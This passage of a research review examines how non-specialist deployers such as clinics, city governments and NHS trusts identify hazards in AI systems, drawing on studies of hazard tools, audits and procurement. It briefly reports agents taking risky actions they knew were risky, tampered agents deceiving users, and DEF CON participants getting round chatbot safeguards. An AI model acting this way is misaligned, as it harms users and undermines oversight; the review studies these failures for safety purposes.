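Seven people with experience in responsible AI, four of whom co-wrote the paper, rated the 989 harms from all stages for likelihood and severity. Each harm received scores from three raters, who did not know which aid the participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly with any of the aids. If the scores are right, participants found more harms without resorting to less plausible ones.

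But the raters barely agreed with one another. Their average kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, little better than chance. When one participant suggested that an inaccurate summary might damage a journalist's reputation, the three raters scored the likelihood of this harm as 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Scores this inconsistent could easily hide a real change in quality. Wang and colleagues suggest that the raters' different backgrounds affected their judgments, and say that the raters should ideally be people from the relevant field or people the system might harm. This makes precision very hard to measure, since specialists may disagree about which hazards are worth including.

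Farsight also changed where people began their search. Before using it, most participants started from the ways a model can fail, such as inventing facts. Afterwards, more of them started by asking who would use the feature and for what. They also thought more about people who might be harmed even though they would never use the feature.

The larger number of harms is less encouraging for a clinic than it seems, because Google's employees already knew how models fail and the tool reminded them to think about people. A receptionist already thinks about patients, but needs help anticipating how the model might fail. Farsight's examples might provide that help, but the experiment did not test anyone in the receptionist's position.

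People who are shown an incident may not see its relevance. In the second stage, Farsight often displayed a report about bias in software that judges the mood of a text. Some participants immediately suspected that the toxicity detector might have the same fault, while others overlooked the report. Participants rated the incident reports lower than Farsight's other features, partly because many seemed unrelated to the task. A practice manager who reads about false citations in a court case might likewise fail to connect them with an invented date of birth on a referral.

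Some participants found the experience discouraging. They had learned about many possible harms and had no idea how to prevent them.

### Judging a system from its documents

A deployer choosing a product often has to rely on what the supplier has written about it. Developers' model cards rarely contain much about risk, so *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that writes a fuller report. The tool takes a model's description, finds the cards of similar models and records of related incidents, and uses a language model to turn them into a list of risks and precautions. It groups the risks by the uses they apply to.

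Fifty AI developers first compared these reports with ordinary model cards. Each wrote an email asking a manager to approve a model for screening job applicants. They rated the new report 4.46 out of 5 for covering a wide range of risks, compared with 3.40 for the ordinary card, and 74% preferred the new report. These ratings are opinions about the documents, and a reader who does not know which risks are missing cannot reliably judge how complete a report is.

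The second experiment tested whether the reports affected people's reasoning. It involved 38 developers, 40 user interface designers, and 37 people in journalism, marketing and other media jobs. Each participant chose between two models for describing photographs on web pages, and between another two for producing subtitles. For each use, they first chose using only the models' descriptions. Then they read about a real incident involving that use, along with either the ordinary cards or the new reports, and could change their choice. Three of the researchers counted the risks and precautions in participants' explanations and scored the quality of the reasoning.

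With the new reports, developers mentioned significantly more risks and precautions, and designers mentioned significantly more risks. Both groups also reasoned better. The media professionals improved slightly, but the difference was not statistically significant. Yet they were the most likely to prefer the new reports (70%, compared with 63% of designers and 58% of developers). They were also the group most like a deployer's staff, because they do the kind of work the models were intended for.

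Rao and colleagues deliberately paired models of similar quality, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone made a better choice. After reading the new reports, 82% of developers changed their choice, compared with 76% after reading ordinary cards. Developers and media professionals also became less confident after reading about the risks. The new reports seemed to reduce confidence more than the ordinary cards did, but the difference was not significant in any group.

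Rao and colleagues calculated recall for the software but not for the people who used it. They gave the tool only the models' descriptions and compared its suggestions with the risks listed in 215 popular model cards. The version they chose to test with users found 75% of the listed risks, and 20% of its suggestions matched one. When the researchers examined its suggestions for ten models by hand, they judged most to be relevant even though the original cards had omitted them, so its true precision is probably much higher than 20%. The 75% recall is less impressive than it seems, because developers' cards leave out many of the harms that appear in incident records.

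*Impact Assessment Card* (2025) reports an experiment with a wider range of people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance specialists and 105 members of the American public. The card is a short summary of a system's data, benefits, risks and safeguards. Participants read either the card or a longer report about an invented supermarket system, then wrote an email arguing for or against it. They repeated the task with the other type of document and a different system. One system recognised customers' faces at the checkout, and the other read number plates in the car park. Two researchers scored the emails from 1 to 5 without knowing which document each person had read.

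| Group | Quality with long report | Quality with card | Arguments with long report | Arguments with card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 2.61 | 3.53 |
| Compliance specialists | 2.31 | 3.59 | 2.95 | 3.26 |
| Members of the public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 1.57 | 2.34 |

Members of the public wrote weaker emails than the specialists when both used the same document, but their emails with the card scored higher than developers' emails with the long report. Members of the public also took about a minute less with the card than with the long report. How much participants said they knew about AI made no significant difference to the quality of their emails. People can evidently use a clear statement of a risk without knowing much about the technology, which is encouraging for managers who have to rely on a supplier's explanation.

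The groups can be compared only roughly because they had different tasks. Developers and compliance specialists wrote to an ethics committee, whereas members of the public wrote to the organisation using the system. The scoring may also have favoured the card, since an email had to cover risks, data, benefits and safeguards to score highest, and these are the card's main headings.

More importantly for deployers, participants in this experiment did not have to find any hazards, because whoever wrote the card had already done so. If the card had left out the most dangerous fault in the checkout system, an email could still have received full marks without mentioning it. The result shows that a good summary helps people use what a supplier discloses, but it does not show whether they would notice what the supplier leaves out.

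Some studies rely even more on what users say about a document or tool. *Atlas of AI Risks* (2025) describes a tool that explains the uses of facial recognition to the public. One measure was the share of people who agreed that the tool had helped them understand the risks and benefits, but someone could agree and still not know about the main hazard.

### Public red-teaming and user-led audits

People with access to a system can try it instead of imagining how it will behave. In red-teaming, they play the part of an attacker to find out what they can make it do. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes an event at the hacker convention DEF CON where more than 2,000 hackers, students and researchers tested chatbots from companies including Meta, Google and OpenAI. Participants got round the chatbots' safeguards and obtained instructions for illegal activities.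 The US government and its standards institute, NIST, have since launched nationwide exercises.

An event where many participants were hackers provides little evidence of which hazards a clinic's staff could find. The participants were also attacking general chatbots, which had no patient records or appointment diary to damage.

In a user-led audit, ordinary users look for harmful behaviour, including behaviour that occurs unprovoked. In *WeAudit* (2025), 45 students from subjects including computer science, design and public policy audited a system that turns written descriptions into pictures. After a ten-minute introduction to the biases of such systems, they spent 40 minutes trying different descriptions and reporting harmful results. They submitted 164 reports.

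One student from Pakistan asked for pictures of Pakistani people and saw nothing wrong with them until comparing them with pictures of Indian people, which were of much higher quality. Comparisons of this kind featured in 74% of the reports. A clinic could do the same by giving its agent two referrals that differ only in the patient's name or age, then checking whether the bookings differ. This needs no technical knowledge, although someone has to decide which details to vary.

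The students' reports covered a fairly narrow range. Race and gender made up 69% of the labels they used to describe the groups affected, and hardly any reports concerned combinations of two less obvious characteristics, such as age and income. One likely reason is that the researchers introduced the exercise as a search for bias and offered examples from expert audits. Students who viewed more examples reported harms at a higher rate, but many of their reports were variations on what they had just seen. The examples seem to have both helped students start and influenced where they looked.

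To check the reports, the researchers rated them and recruited 84 people online to read them. On average, 80% of the online readers said they could understand why the student considered the result harmful, and the researchers' ratings mostly agreed. In a few cases, however, every researcher understood the harm but most of the online readers did not. The researchers suspect that these reports came from members of minorities who were poorly represented among the readers. A clinic whose staff voted on which hazards to accept could lose a valid warning in the same way.

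Ten people who evaluate AI systems in industry also reviewed the reports and found them useful. *WeAudit* concludes that the students uncovered biases that nobody had previously detected. That is plausible, particularly for faults that affect a student's own community, but the evidence is mainly the reviewers' reactions and the students' own accounts. Without a list of the faults that specialists already knew about, we cannot tell how many of the 164 reports were new.

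### Looking for failures with and without AI help

Park and colleagues measured how often non-specialists succeed when they test a running system. Their 71 participants were university students, most of whom had never tried red-teaming. Each spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping assistant alone and another 12 minutes doing so with AI help. About half got the AI help first. One AI helper suggested messages to send, another pointed out possible failures in the replies, and a third drafted a report for the student to edit.

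| | Without AI help | With AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent as tests | 248 | 310 |
| Failures found | 11 (4.4%) | 51 (16.5%) |
| Average number of approaches each student tried | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| Average number of types of failure each student looked for | 2.4 | 2.6 |

Working unaided, the 71 students found only 11 failures between them, so at most 11 students found any. With help, 30 students had a higher success rate and six had a lower one. The other 35 found nothing in either session. It is hard to tell whether they searched badly, because nobody knew how many failures the assistant had. The test was also very short, at twelve minutes.

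The formula for several people looking for the same hazard also works for repeated tests, and it gives a rough estimate of how much longer a clinic might need. At the students' unaided rate of 4.4%, it takes 67 messages to reach a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, or almost four hours at their pace of one message every three and a half minutes, including the time spent on reports. At the aided rate of 16.5%, it takes 17 messages and about three-quarters of an hour. The real times would vary greatly, because some people and some messages are much more likely to succeed than others. Finding all the failures would also be much harder than finding one.

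AI help increased the number of failures students found much more than the number of types of failure they looked for. The rise in types, from 2.4 to 2.6 per student, was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the unaided students looked for every type of failure and tried every approach in the researchers' classification, but only two of the 71 tested whether the assistant would reveal private information. A random group of five unaided students would have a 14% chance of including at least one of those two. A clinic's staff would probably think of privacy more often than people testing a shopping assistant, but a small team could still leave out whole types of test.

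Help from AI can also make people less independent. Some students said the suggested messages gave them ideas they would never have had, while others found that the suggestions restricted their thinking. The students often accepted the AI's judgments and draft reports with few changes, so their approval was not a fully independent check. The shopping assistant and its AI testers also ran on closely related Google models, so they may have shared blind spots, like the fraud-detection agents that Reid and colleagues describe.

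Four people who evaluate AI in online retail later examined the students' results. They wanted to know which tests had found failures and which had found nothing, and whether they could repeat the tests that found failures after someone had fixed the problems. A clinic should keep similar records of its trials so that, if the supplier changes the model, staff can repeat the tests that the old version passed.

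Many AI agents would be harder to test than this shopping assistant. Park and colleagues call it an agent, but it only replied with a few sentences of advice, so the student could read everything it had done. The clinic's agent works across several systems at once. If it misses a letter, nothing unusual appears on the screen, and the tester will find the failure only by comparing the day's bookings with the inbox.

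## Surveys and field studies of organisations that deploy AI

In an ordinary organisation, people may not look for an AI system's hazards unless a manager decides that they should, whereas in an experiment a researcher chooses the system, sets aside the time and asks them to look. Most research on how organisations handle AI risks concerns older technology. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of studies up to August 2025, found that most examined conventional machine learning with no specific focus on generative AI. The most detailed evidence on deployers comes from city governments and hospitals.

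### Who checks AI in American cities

Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven cities, mostly from technology or innovation departments. All seven cities used AI, such as chatbots and number plate readers, from outside suppliers, and five could not build their own.

Whether anyone assessed a system depended partly on its price. For expensive purchases, a panel usually scores competing bids and the city negotiates a contract. Below a set amount, employees can often buy items themselves with a city payment card. This works for simple goods such as pencils, but even a free AI tool can do serious harm. In one city, an employee used a free transcription tool that collected data without proper consent, and the supplier could have used residents' information to improve its models.

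Some IT departments learned of AI purchases only afterwards, if at all. One employee believed that the city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had. Suppliers can also add AI to software that a city already uses, without a new purchase. Six of the 19 employees described difficulty turning such features off. A clinic that looks for hazards only when it buys something could miss an AI feature that an update adds to its booking software.

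Reviewers commonly checked security, ease of use and compatibility with the city's other systems. They were less likely to ask how often a system gave wrong answers, because people tend to assume that ordinary software does what its programmers intended. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might invent facts. The interviews ended in June 2024, so staff may know more now, but inventing facts was already one of the best-known faults of chatbots at the time.

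Three cities had set up a separate AI review, which could also cover free tools. In one city, the IT director rejected a purchase after the supplier refused to give basic information about its model's performance. In others, reviewers could not stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead even though the supplier had not met the city's standards. Cities also often had to sign a contract before they could try the system, and a clinic in that position could not run a trial before committing itself. After the AI had caused harm, three employees regretted the contract terms they had negotiated.

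Johnson and colleagues found the cities through personal contacts, and large cities were overrepresented. Employees in smaller cities were less likely to know where to get help. A school or small firm with no IT department would probably check less than these cities did.

### What suppliers tell deployers

Many American public bodies now send suppliers the GovAI FactSheet, a list of 23 open-ended questions about an AI product. It comes from a coalition of more than 600 public organisations. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) analyses suppliers' answers and reports that agencies struggle to interpret them. For example, a privacy specialist told Johnson and colleagues that her city could ask for a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions match the outcomes, but nobody knew what value would be good enough.

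Other suppliers refused to answer, often claiming that the information was their intellectual property. Some would not say how accurate their system was for different groups of people, or whether they would train their models on the city's data.

The supplier of a product may know little about the model inside it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 model developers on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models. The average score was 41. IBM scored 95, while Midjourney and xAI scored 14. The average had been 58 a year earlier, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the researchers kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter.

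The table lists some facts that would help a clinic find hazards, and what these two studies found about their availability.

| What the clinic needs to know | Why it matters | What suppliers disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks the developer found in testing | Staff can look for the same faults in their own trial | Four of 13 developers published risk tests when they released the model (Wan and colleagues) |
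| How well the built-in safeguards work | Staff can judge how closely to check the output | Three of 13 published this (Wan and colleagues) |
| How the developer labels and retires versions of the model | Earlier trial results may not apply to a new version | Six of 13 published no policy on this, though all 13 published a log of changes (Wan and colleagues) |
| Whether the model had seen the test questions in training | High scores may exaggerate its ability | None of 13 published this (Wan and colleagues) |
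| How accurate the system is for different groups | Some patients may get worse service than others | Suppliers refused to tell some cities (Johnson and colleagues) |
| Whether the supplier trains models on customers' data | Patients' information could leave the clinic's control | Suppliers refused to tell some cities (Johnson and colleagues) |

Developers do better at telling customers how to use their models. On average they met 75% of the indicators on safeguards for use by others, which include instructions for responsible use and protection against attacks. All 13 stated which uses they allow and forbid. These documents can help a clinic avoid known mistakes, but it also needs to know how the model fails when staff follow the instructions.

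The scores are for models from early 2025, which newer ones have replaced. A large customer may also learn more in private than a developer publishes. Still, the gap between IBM and the rest suggests that developers could disclose much more if they chose to. The three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses.

### The hazard log in English healthcare

Organisations that deploy digital products in England's National Health Service (NHS) must by law record the hazards. The standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to assess a product's risks to patients, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that deploys the product to assess them again in its own setting. Under NHS guidance, organisations should not adopt a product that does not meet the standards.

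A clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in digital safety, leads the process. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer may run hazard workshops, check the evidence that each risk has been reduced or accepted, and review the hazard log.

A hazard log is a table that the organisation updates for as long as it uses the product. Each row typically describes a hazard, its causes, the harm it could do, how severe and likely that harm is, and the controls against it. These invented entries, without the risk ratings, are for an AI tool that listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical notes:

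| Hazard | Possible cause | Harm | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The note omits an allergy | Patient and parent spoke at once | The patient receives a dangerous drug | The doctor confirms allergies aloud before signing | Staff compare a sample of notes with recordings |
| The note records a symptom that the patient denied having | The tool missed the word "no" | The patient has unnecessary tests | The doctor corrects the draft | Staff count corrections each month |
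| The tool starts leaving out details it used to include | The supplier changed the model | A later doctor lacks important information | The supplier gives notice and staff repeat the original tests | Staff keep the results for each version |

A doctor without training in machine learning could probably think of the first two hazards. The third is less obvious to anyone who does not know that suppliers change their models.

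Grimes and Oskrochi (2025), in *The NHS's digital blind spot*, say that a letter from NHS England about these note-taking tools revealed that many clinicians did not know their legal obligations. They base this on their own experience as clinicians and advisers, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

A larger study, *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, covered digital products of every kind, not just AI. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in early 2025, and 204 replied. Only 17% of the products with available data had documented assessments from both the manufacturer and the deployer, and 70% had neither. About 78% lacked the deployer's assessment. Thirteen organisations reported full compliance, including one with 50 products.

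Some organisations had no central register and could not easily find their records, so a missing document does not prove that nobody thought about the hazards. An organisation that has the right document may have copied it from another hospital or barely changed a template. Oskrochi and colleagues did not assess the quality of the documents, so their figures cannot show how many hazards the officers found.

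Many of the undocumented products are old. In Digital Health's *NHS trusts warned that 'legacy debt' could pose patient safety risk* (2025), clinical safety officers warn about systems that nobody ever assessed. The same article cites a BBC investigation that found 126 cases of serious harm linked to IT problems at 31 NHS trusts (the bodies that run hospitals and other services). The officers' council argued that a system with years of trouble-free use is probably less risky. Oskrochi and colleagues disagree, because some faults stay hidden. One error in software that calculates patients' risk of heart disease and stroke lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.

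Follow-up research by the same group helps explain the low compliance. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* reports that trusts had the equivalent of 1.3 full-time safety officers on average. The earlier study found an average of 107 products per trust, so each full-time officer would cover about 80 products and have less than three working days a year for each. The actual time per product is probably lower, because most officers do this work alongside another job. Eleven organisations had made the work part of a senior leader's role, such as the chief nurse's.

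Lack of time was one cause, but the researchers also found that organisations misunderstood the standards and had poor systems for overseeing the work. Officers typically qualify after nine to 12 hours of training, much of it online. Some of the researchers sell clinical safety services, which is a reason for caution about their call for a larger and more professional workforce. Their compliance figures come from the NHS organisations themselves.

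### A hospital that completed eight analyses out of 19

A Finnish study shows in more detail what happens when staff are willing to look for hazards but have other work to do. In *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, Färlin-Helin, Narsakka and colleagues (2026) describe introducing FMEA to a university hospital's department for children and adolescents in 2024. The department had never used a method for finding hazards in advance. One of the researchers worked there and led every session.

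Over six months, people in the department proposed 19 topics, and teams completed eight analyses. Seven others did not go ahead because the participants lacked time. In three cases, the person responsible for the process thought an analysis unnecessary. One unit wanted to take part but could not find a suitable process.

Each analysis team had three to six members, including the researcher, and spent two to four hours in meetings. The eight analyses took about 100 person-hours in total, or roughly 13 each. At that rate, the seven analyses abandoned for lack of time would have needed about 90 more person-hours in a department with 410 staff.

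The department as a whole could probably have found those hours, but it may have been harder to free the right nurse, doctor and therapist at the same time. One team had to hold its second meeting online for this reason. The person in charge of the unit or process always decided whether to do an analysis, so a nurse who was worried about a hazard could not start one without that person's approval. "No time" may therefore sometimes have meant that a manager considered other work more important.

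The reported reasons did not include staff finding FMEA too difficult, and every team that began an analysis finished it. The teams identified 59 possible failures and planned 52 corrective actions. The highest risk scores came from the two digital projects, a patient app and a new records system. For the app, one team proposed making incoming messages visible to all employees.

This is good evidence that a lack of time and authority can prevent an analysis, however able the team is, but it does not show that the teams were good at finding hazards. Färlin-Helin and colleagues had no reference list or comparison group against which to judge the teams' findings, and the teams found fewer failures than those in earlier studies. The teams analysed their own work with guidance from an experienced colleague, and none of the topics was an AI system. Färlin-Helin and colleagues also did not check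 whether anyone carried out the corrective actions. A clinic could use the 13 person-hours as a rough minimum when planning an analysis of its agent, then add time for questioning the supplier and testing.

### How far to trust what deployers report

Interviews and information requests reveal only what people know and are willing to disclose. In the NHS study, some trusts reported three digital products and others more than 1,000, partly because they disagreed about what counted. The city employee who knew of no AI purchases was presumably honest but mistaken. Staff may also describe the official procedure rather than what they do when they are busy.

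These studies can show whether an organisation had a reviewer, a document or enough time for a meeting. They did not compare deployers' lists of hazards with the hazards of the systems those deployers used, so they did not measure what share of the hazards deployers identified.

### Should non-specialists be doing this work?

One response to these findings is that a practice manager should not have to search for AI hazards, because the supplier knows the product better, can test it thousands of times, and can fix a fault once for every customer. Under the English standards, hundreds of organisations may each have to assess the same product, often relying on an officer with less than two days' training. Seven of the 19 city employees also thought suppliers should be responsible for monitoring and auditing performance.

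Saeri and colleagues similarly argue that deployers would act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe risks. This is persuasive for AI that helps someone build a weapon, which a clinic cannot stop, but much less so for an agent that texts a teenager's appointment details to a shared family phone, because only the clinic is likely to know who shares the phone.

Suppliers also have a commercial reason to withhold unfavourable results. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked well, but the supplier provided neither test results nor advice on how to obtain them, so staff had to devise their own measures. Johnson and colleagues conclude that public employees should do most of this work because they are better placed to represent residents' needs, although many of those employees doubted they had the skills or time.

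Hiring a specialist would solve part of the problem. Some cities paid consultants for strategic advice, and others worked with university researchers to evaluate a pilot. But a specialist would still depend on the receptionist's knowledge of the patients, and a small clinic may be able to afford only one visit before launch. It would then have nobody to call if the supplier later changed the model.

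It is better for suppliers and deployers to divide the work according to what each knows. One of the cities did this successfully with autonomous drones. The supplier explained the technology's limitations, and the city changed its rules to keep the drones out of places where they would be inaccurate. The NHS studies recommend a similar division on a larger scale, with a central assessment of each product and local management of its risks. That would spare hospitals from repeating the same technical work and leave their safety officers more time for hazards that depend on local patients and staff.

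This division works only if the supplier discloses what it knows and the deployer can refuse a product when the answers are inadequate. Many of the cities' suppliers did not disclose enough, and some reviewers had no power to refuse a product. Making suppliers legally responsible for technical hazards could improve disclosure, but the clinic would still need someone with time to examine how the agent fits into its work and authority to delay the launch.

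## Tools that could close the gap

A practice manager with the time to look for hazards and the authority to delay a launch may still know too little about AI to find many of them. The easiest way to get that knowledge is now to ask a language model. The manager can describe the clinic's seven steps and get a list of 50 possible hazards within a minute. Whether this helps depends on how many of the real hazards are on the list and what the staff do after reading it.

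### Hazard lists written by language models

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several of the first tests, which are mostly of historical interest. In a 2023 test, 64% of a model's answers about hazards contained useful information. In a 2024 test, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT wrote for an STPA.

Results from 2025 vary widely. Siddique reports that when four leading models attempted a HAZOP, only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini each carry out an STPA alone and found weaknesses in both.

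Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, got much better results by giving GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's braking system and a list of losses and hazards that people had already written. Reviewers who knew STPA judged 39 of the model's 50 unsafe control actions correct and useful, six correct but useless, and five wrong. They also accepted 49 of its 50 loss scenarios, but they seem to have been generous. The list included hazards from other systems, such as a satellite failing to collect data, and the reviewers marked all 22 scenarios about these hazards correct and useful. The test material also came from the STPA handbook, which GPT-4o may have seen in training.

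The comparison most relevant to deployers involves an AI product, the Radiation Planning Assistant, which outlines tumours and organs on a scan and plans the patient's radiotherapy. Two earlier teams of experts had analysed it with FMEA and listed 68 and 290 possible failures. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2026), Nair, Court and colleagues tested whether four language models could add to these lists. The models produced 190 candidate failures. The researchers rejected 44 as vague, implausible or irrelevant and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 failures that neither earlier team had listed.

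Only three of the 79 scored as high risk, and all three concerned staff behaviour. Staff might skip a check because they assume the software has done it, leave the check to a colleague, or never decide whose job it is. Two groups of users in South Africa found these risks plausible but had safeguards against them. The clinic has the same hazard if everyone assumes somebody else reads the agent's daily list.

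These results are encouraging but do not show what a practice manager could achieve. The people guiding the models included medical physicists and software developers, all with at least three years' experience of the product. They might also have found new failures in another session without a model. Deciding what to reject also took judgement. For example, they rejected as "not meaningful" the possibility that staff might hesitate to raise concerns, which many hospitals would consider a real hazard.

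| Study | System | Items written | Judged valid | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | Aircraft brakes | 50 unsafe control actions | 45 (90%), of which 39 useful | The model may have seen the example before |
| Raeisdanaei and colleagues | Aircraft brakes | 50 loss scenarios | 50 (100%), of which 49 useful | 22 were about other systems' hazards |
| Nair and colleagues | AI for planning radiotherapy | 190 failures | 146 (77%), including duplicates | Experts guided the models |

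The table has no column for recall because neither study measured what share of a system's hazards the models found. Raeisdanaei and colleagues did measure recall on a much easier task, in which the model checked possibilities already written down instead of coming up with them. They gave it 75 pairs of a hazard and a loss and asked whether each pair belonged together. The model identified every link in the handbook, and its precision ranged from 50% to 100% across five systems.

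Language models are poor at judging which hazards matter most. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine models on cases from real car-safety projects in which a car accelerates or applies power when it should not. The models had to describe what could happen and who was at risk, then rate the danger under the industry's standard. When given examples to imitate, all nine scored above 0.95 out of 1 for naming the people at risk. The best score for connecting the event to its causes and circumstances was 0.20. The best score for assigning the right safety class was 0.261, on a measure that combines precision and recall and gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

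Asking the models to write out their reasoning first made their ratings more dangerous, raising the share of serious cases that they put in the lowest class from 15% to 41%. Nair and colleagues found that models overrated risk, with an average score of 110 compared with the experts' 36. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) tested ChatGPT on six consumer products, and Siddique summarises its performance as adequate for imagining hazards but weak for numerical assessment. A clinic could reasonably use a model to add hazards to its list, but should not let the model decide which ones to ignore.

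### Keeping people at the decision points

Fraunhofer IKS's *From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* warns that simply asking a chatbot to list hazards is unsuitable for safety work, partly because the answers are inconsistently structured and hard to trace. Several tool designs therefore divide the analysis into stages and leave certain decisions to a person.

In the design by Raeisdanaei and colleagues, people choose the losses and hazards and draw the control structure. The model then proposes unsafe control actions, and an engineer deletes the wrong ones and adds others before the model proposes causes. This is meant to save labour, since a system with 20 control actions has 80 combinations of action and type to consider, and four types of cause for each would make 320.

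Hong and colleagues used the model at an earlier stage, to suggest who might have a stake in their trail-recommending chatbot and what each group could lose. People still decided which groups to include, how far to merge similar hazards, and which of the 10 to 15 safeguards proposed for each hazard were worth building. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

A practice manager could make the first of these decisions well, because it requires knowledge of patients and referrers. Deleting wrong entries is harder, as it was for the novices who used SHERPA. A tool for non-specialists should let them keep an entry, delete it, or turn it into a question for the supplier or a test to run before launch.

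The assistant can also fail in ways its user does not see. *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, published in July 2026, applies STPA to an AI tool that carries out STPA. The analysis treats the language model, the software that checks its output, and the engineer as controllers. It identified hazards such as a model version that changes between two parts of an analysis, a report that goes out with unresolved errors, and a system description that someone has tampered with to steer the result.

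The researchers turned these hazards into eight rules for running the tool and wrote another 21 for the analysis itself. The tool logs every call to the model, records the model's version, compares the answers of several models, and blocks the export of a finished report while its checks still find errors. An engineer can override the block but must give a reason, which the tool saves. The tool also creates a slot for every control action and every type of unsafe action, so the model must enter a hazard or explain why none applies.

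When the tool analysed its own design, a strong pair of models produced all eight of the operating rules and 18 of the other 21. A weaker pair produced three of the operating rules and 12 of the others. The scoring checked for particular words, so it shows which subjects the models mentioned, not whether they found the real hazards. The experiments involved no users. Still, a clinic that saves an AI-written analysis without recording the model and its version will struggle to repeat it later.

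It might seem simpler to ask the clinic's agent about its own hazards. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, show why this would be unreliable. They took 328 records of agents doing something risky in simulated tasks and tested nine models in three ways:

| Test | Question or task | Share passed |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Is this action, in a short general description, risky? | Over 98% for every model |
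| Identification | Is there a risk in this full record of what an agent did? | 78% on average |
| Execution | Continue the task from just before the risky action | 13% on average |

A model could identify deleting unchecked files as dangerous and then delete them. The first figure overstates the models' ability to recognise risks, because every description was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The last figure exaggerates the danger in ordinary work, since the researchers chose tasks on which agents had already gone wrong. The models are also old now, but stronger models did not have a consistently smaller gap between recognising a risk and avoiding it.

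A separate checker, which received a short description of each proposed action and could reject it, raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate on the last test from 18% to 80%. The checker ran on the same model as the agent, so the improvement came from giving the model a different task and a clearer description. A clinic could do the same by describing in one sentence what the agent did with a letter and asking another model what might be wrong. The clinic would still need a person to find letters the agent never mentioned.

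### When people stop searching

A fluent list of 50 hazards may give people the impression that little remains to find. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines overreliance as relying on AI without adequate verification, supervision or critical evaluation. According to the paper, overreliance is harder to measure because a language model's output can be partly right. A hazard list can also omit the worst hazard even when every entry is correct, and checking the entries one by one will not reveal the omission.

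Siddique describes four ways in which a model's list could narrow the search. Readers keep to the list's categories. They spend their time checking what is there. They doubt any hazard that the model did not mention, and their managers allow less time because the first draft took minutes. Siddique gives each effect an illustrative size and multiplies them: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10. A reviewer would then keep only a tenth of their usual ability to find what the model missed. If *a* is the share of hazards the model finds and *h* the share the person would find alone, the combined recall is:

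a + (1 − a) × 0.10 × h

With a = 0.65 and h = 0.85, this gives 68%, well below the 85% the expert would have found without any help.

That conclusion depends on the person being an expert. The right-hand column below shows the results of Siddique's formulas with the STRIDE beginners' 36% recall and the other assumptions unchanged.

| Order of work | Expert who finds 85% alone | Beginner who finds 36% alone |
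|---|---|---|
| The model writes a list and the person reviews it | 68% | 66% |
| The person writes a list and the model looks for gaps | 90% | 56% |
| Each writes a list separately, and someone merges them | 84% | 72% |

On these figures, an expert should write first and then consult the model. A beginner gains from the model in any order, and gains most from keeping the lists separate. The formulas assume that a reviewer keeps every real hazard on the model's list, but that a person who has written first accepts only 70% of the model's additions. The beginner's 56% would rise if the clinic kept every suggestion until someone showed it was wrong. Siddique chose the values for illustration, so the results are not evidence about real people, and nobody has measured a model's recall on an agent like the clinic's. The formulas also leave out invalid hazards, which beginners find hard to reject.

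One experiment suggests that a model can make beginners worse at a similar task. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026), 34 computer engineering students looked for flaws, such as ambiguities and contradictions, in specifications for two video games. The researchers had added many of the flaws. Each student inspected one document with ChatGPT and the other without it, a week apart. With ChatGPT, they took about as long and scored about 8% lower on a measure combining recall and precision.

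The students who started without ChatGPT improved by about 12% between sessions, while those who started with it improved by 6% or 7%. Broccia and colleagues suggest overreliance may be the cause, although poor advice from the 2025 versions of ChatGPT could have had the same effect. With so few students, the size of the difference is uncertain. The students had definitions and examples of every type of flaw, so they lacked practice more than knowledge. A receptionist who has never heard of hidden instructions has more to gain from a model's help.

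People may also rate a tool highly despite serious errors. Sarchosoglou, Genitsarios and colleagues (2026) examined seven of their AI assistant's answers in detail in *An AI-assisted, failure mode-based toolkit for proactive risk management in radiotherapy*. The suggested precautions were plausible, but all seven answers contained fabrications, mostly false references to guidelines and invented details of incidents. The 51 radiotherapy professionals who evaluated the toolkit still gave the assistant a median rating of 4 out of 5 for effectiveness.

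Longer explanations may not close the gap. *From Text to Trust* (2025) reports that adding a language model's written analysis to an AI recommendation did not significantly change how accurately people decided or how much they relied on the AI. In Li and colleagues' experiment with tampered agents, only 2.7% of participants correctly identified the deception.

### Does the help also teach?

If staff learn from an AI assistant, they could find more hazards later without it. The best evidence comes from *Tool and tutor?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical trainees being taught to recognise lung cancer on scans at a hospital in China. The AI marked the suspicious spot and estimated the probability of cancer. It was right on 25 of the 30 test cases.

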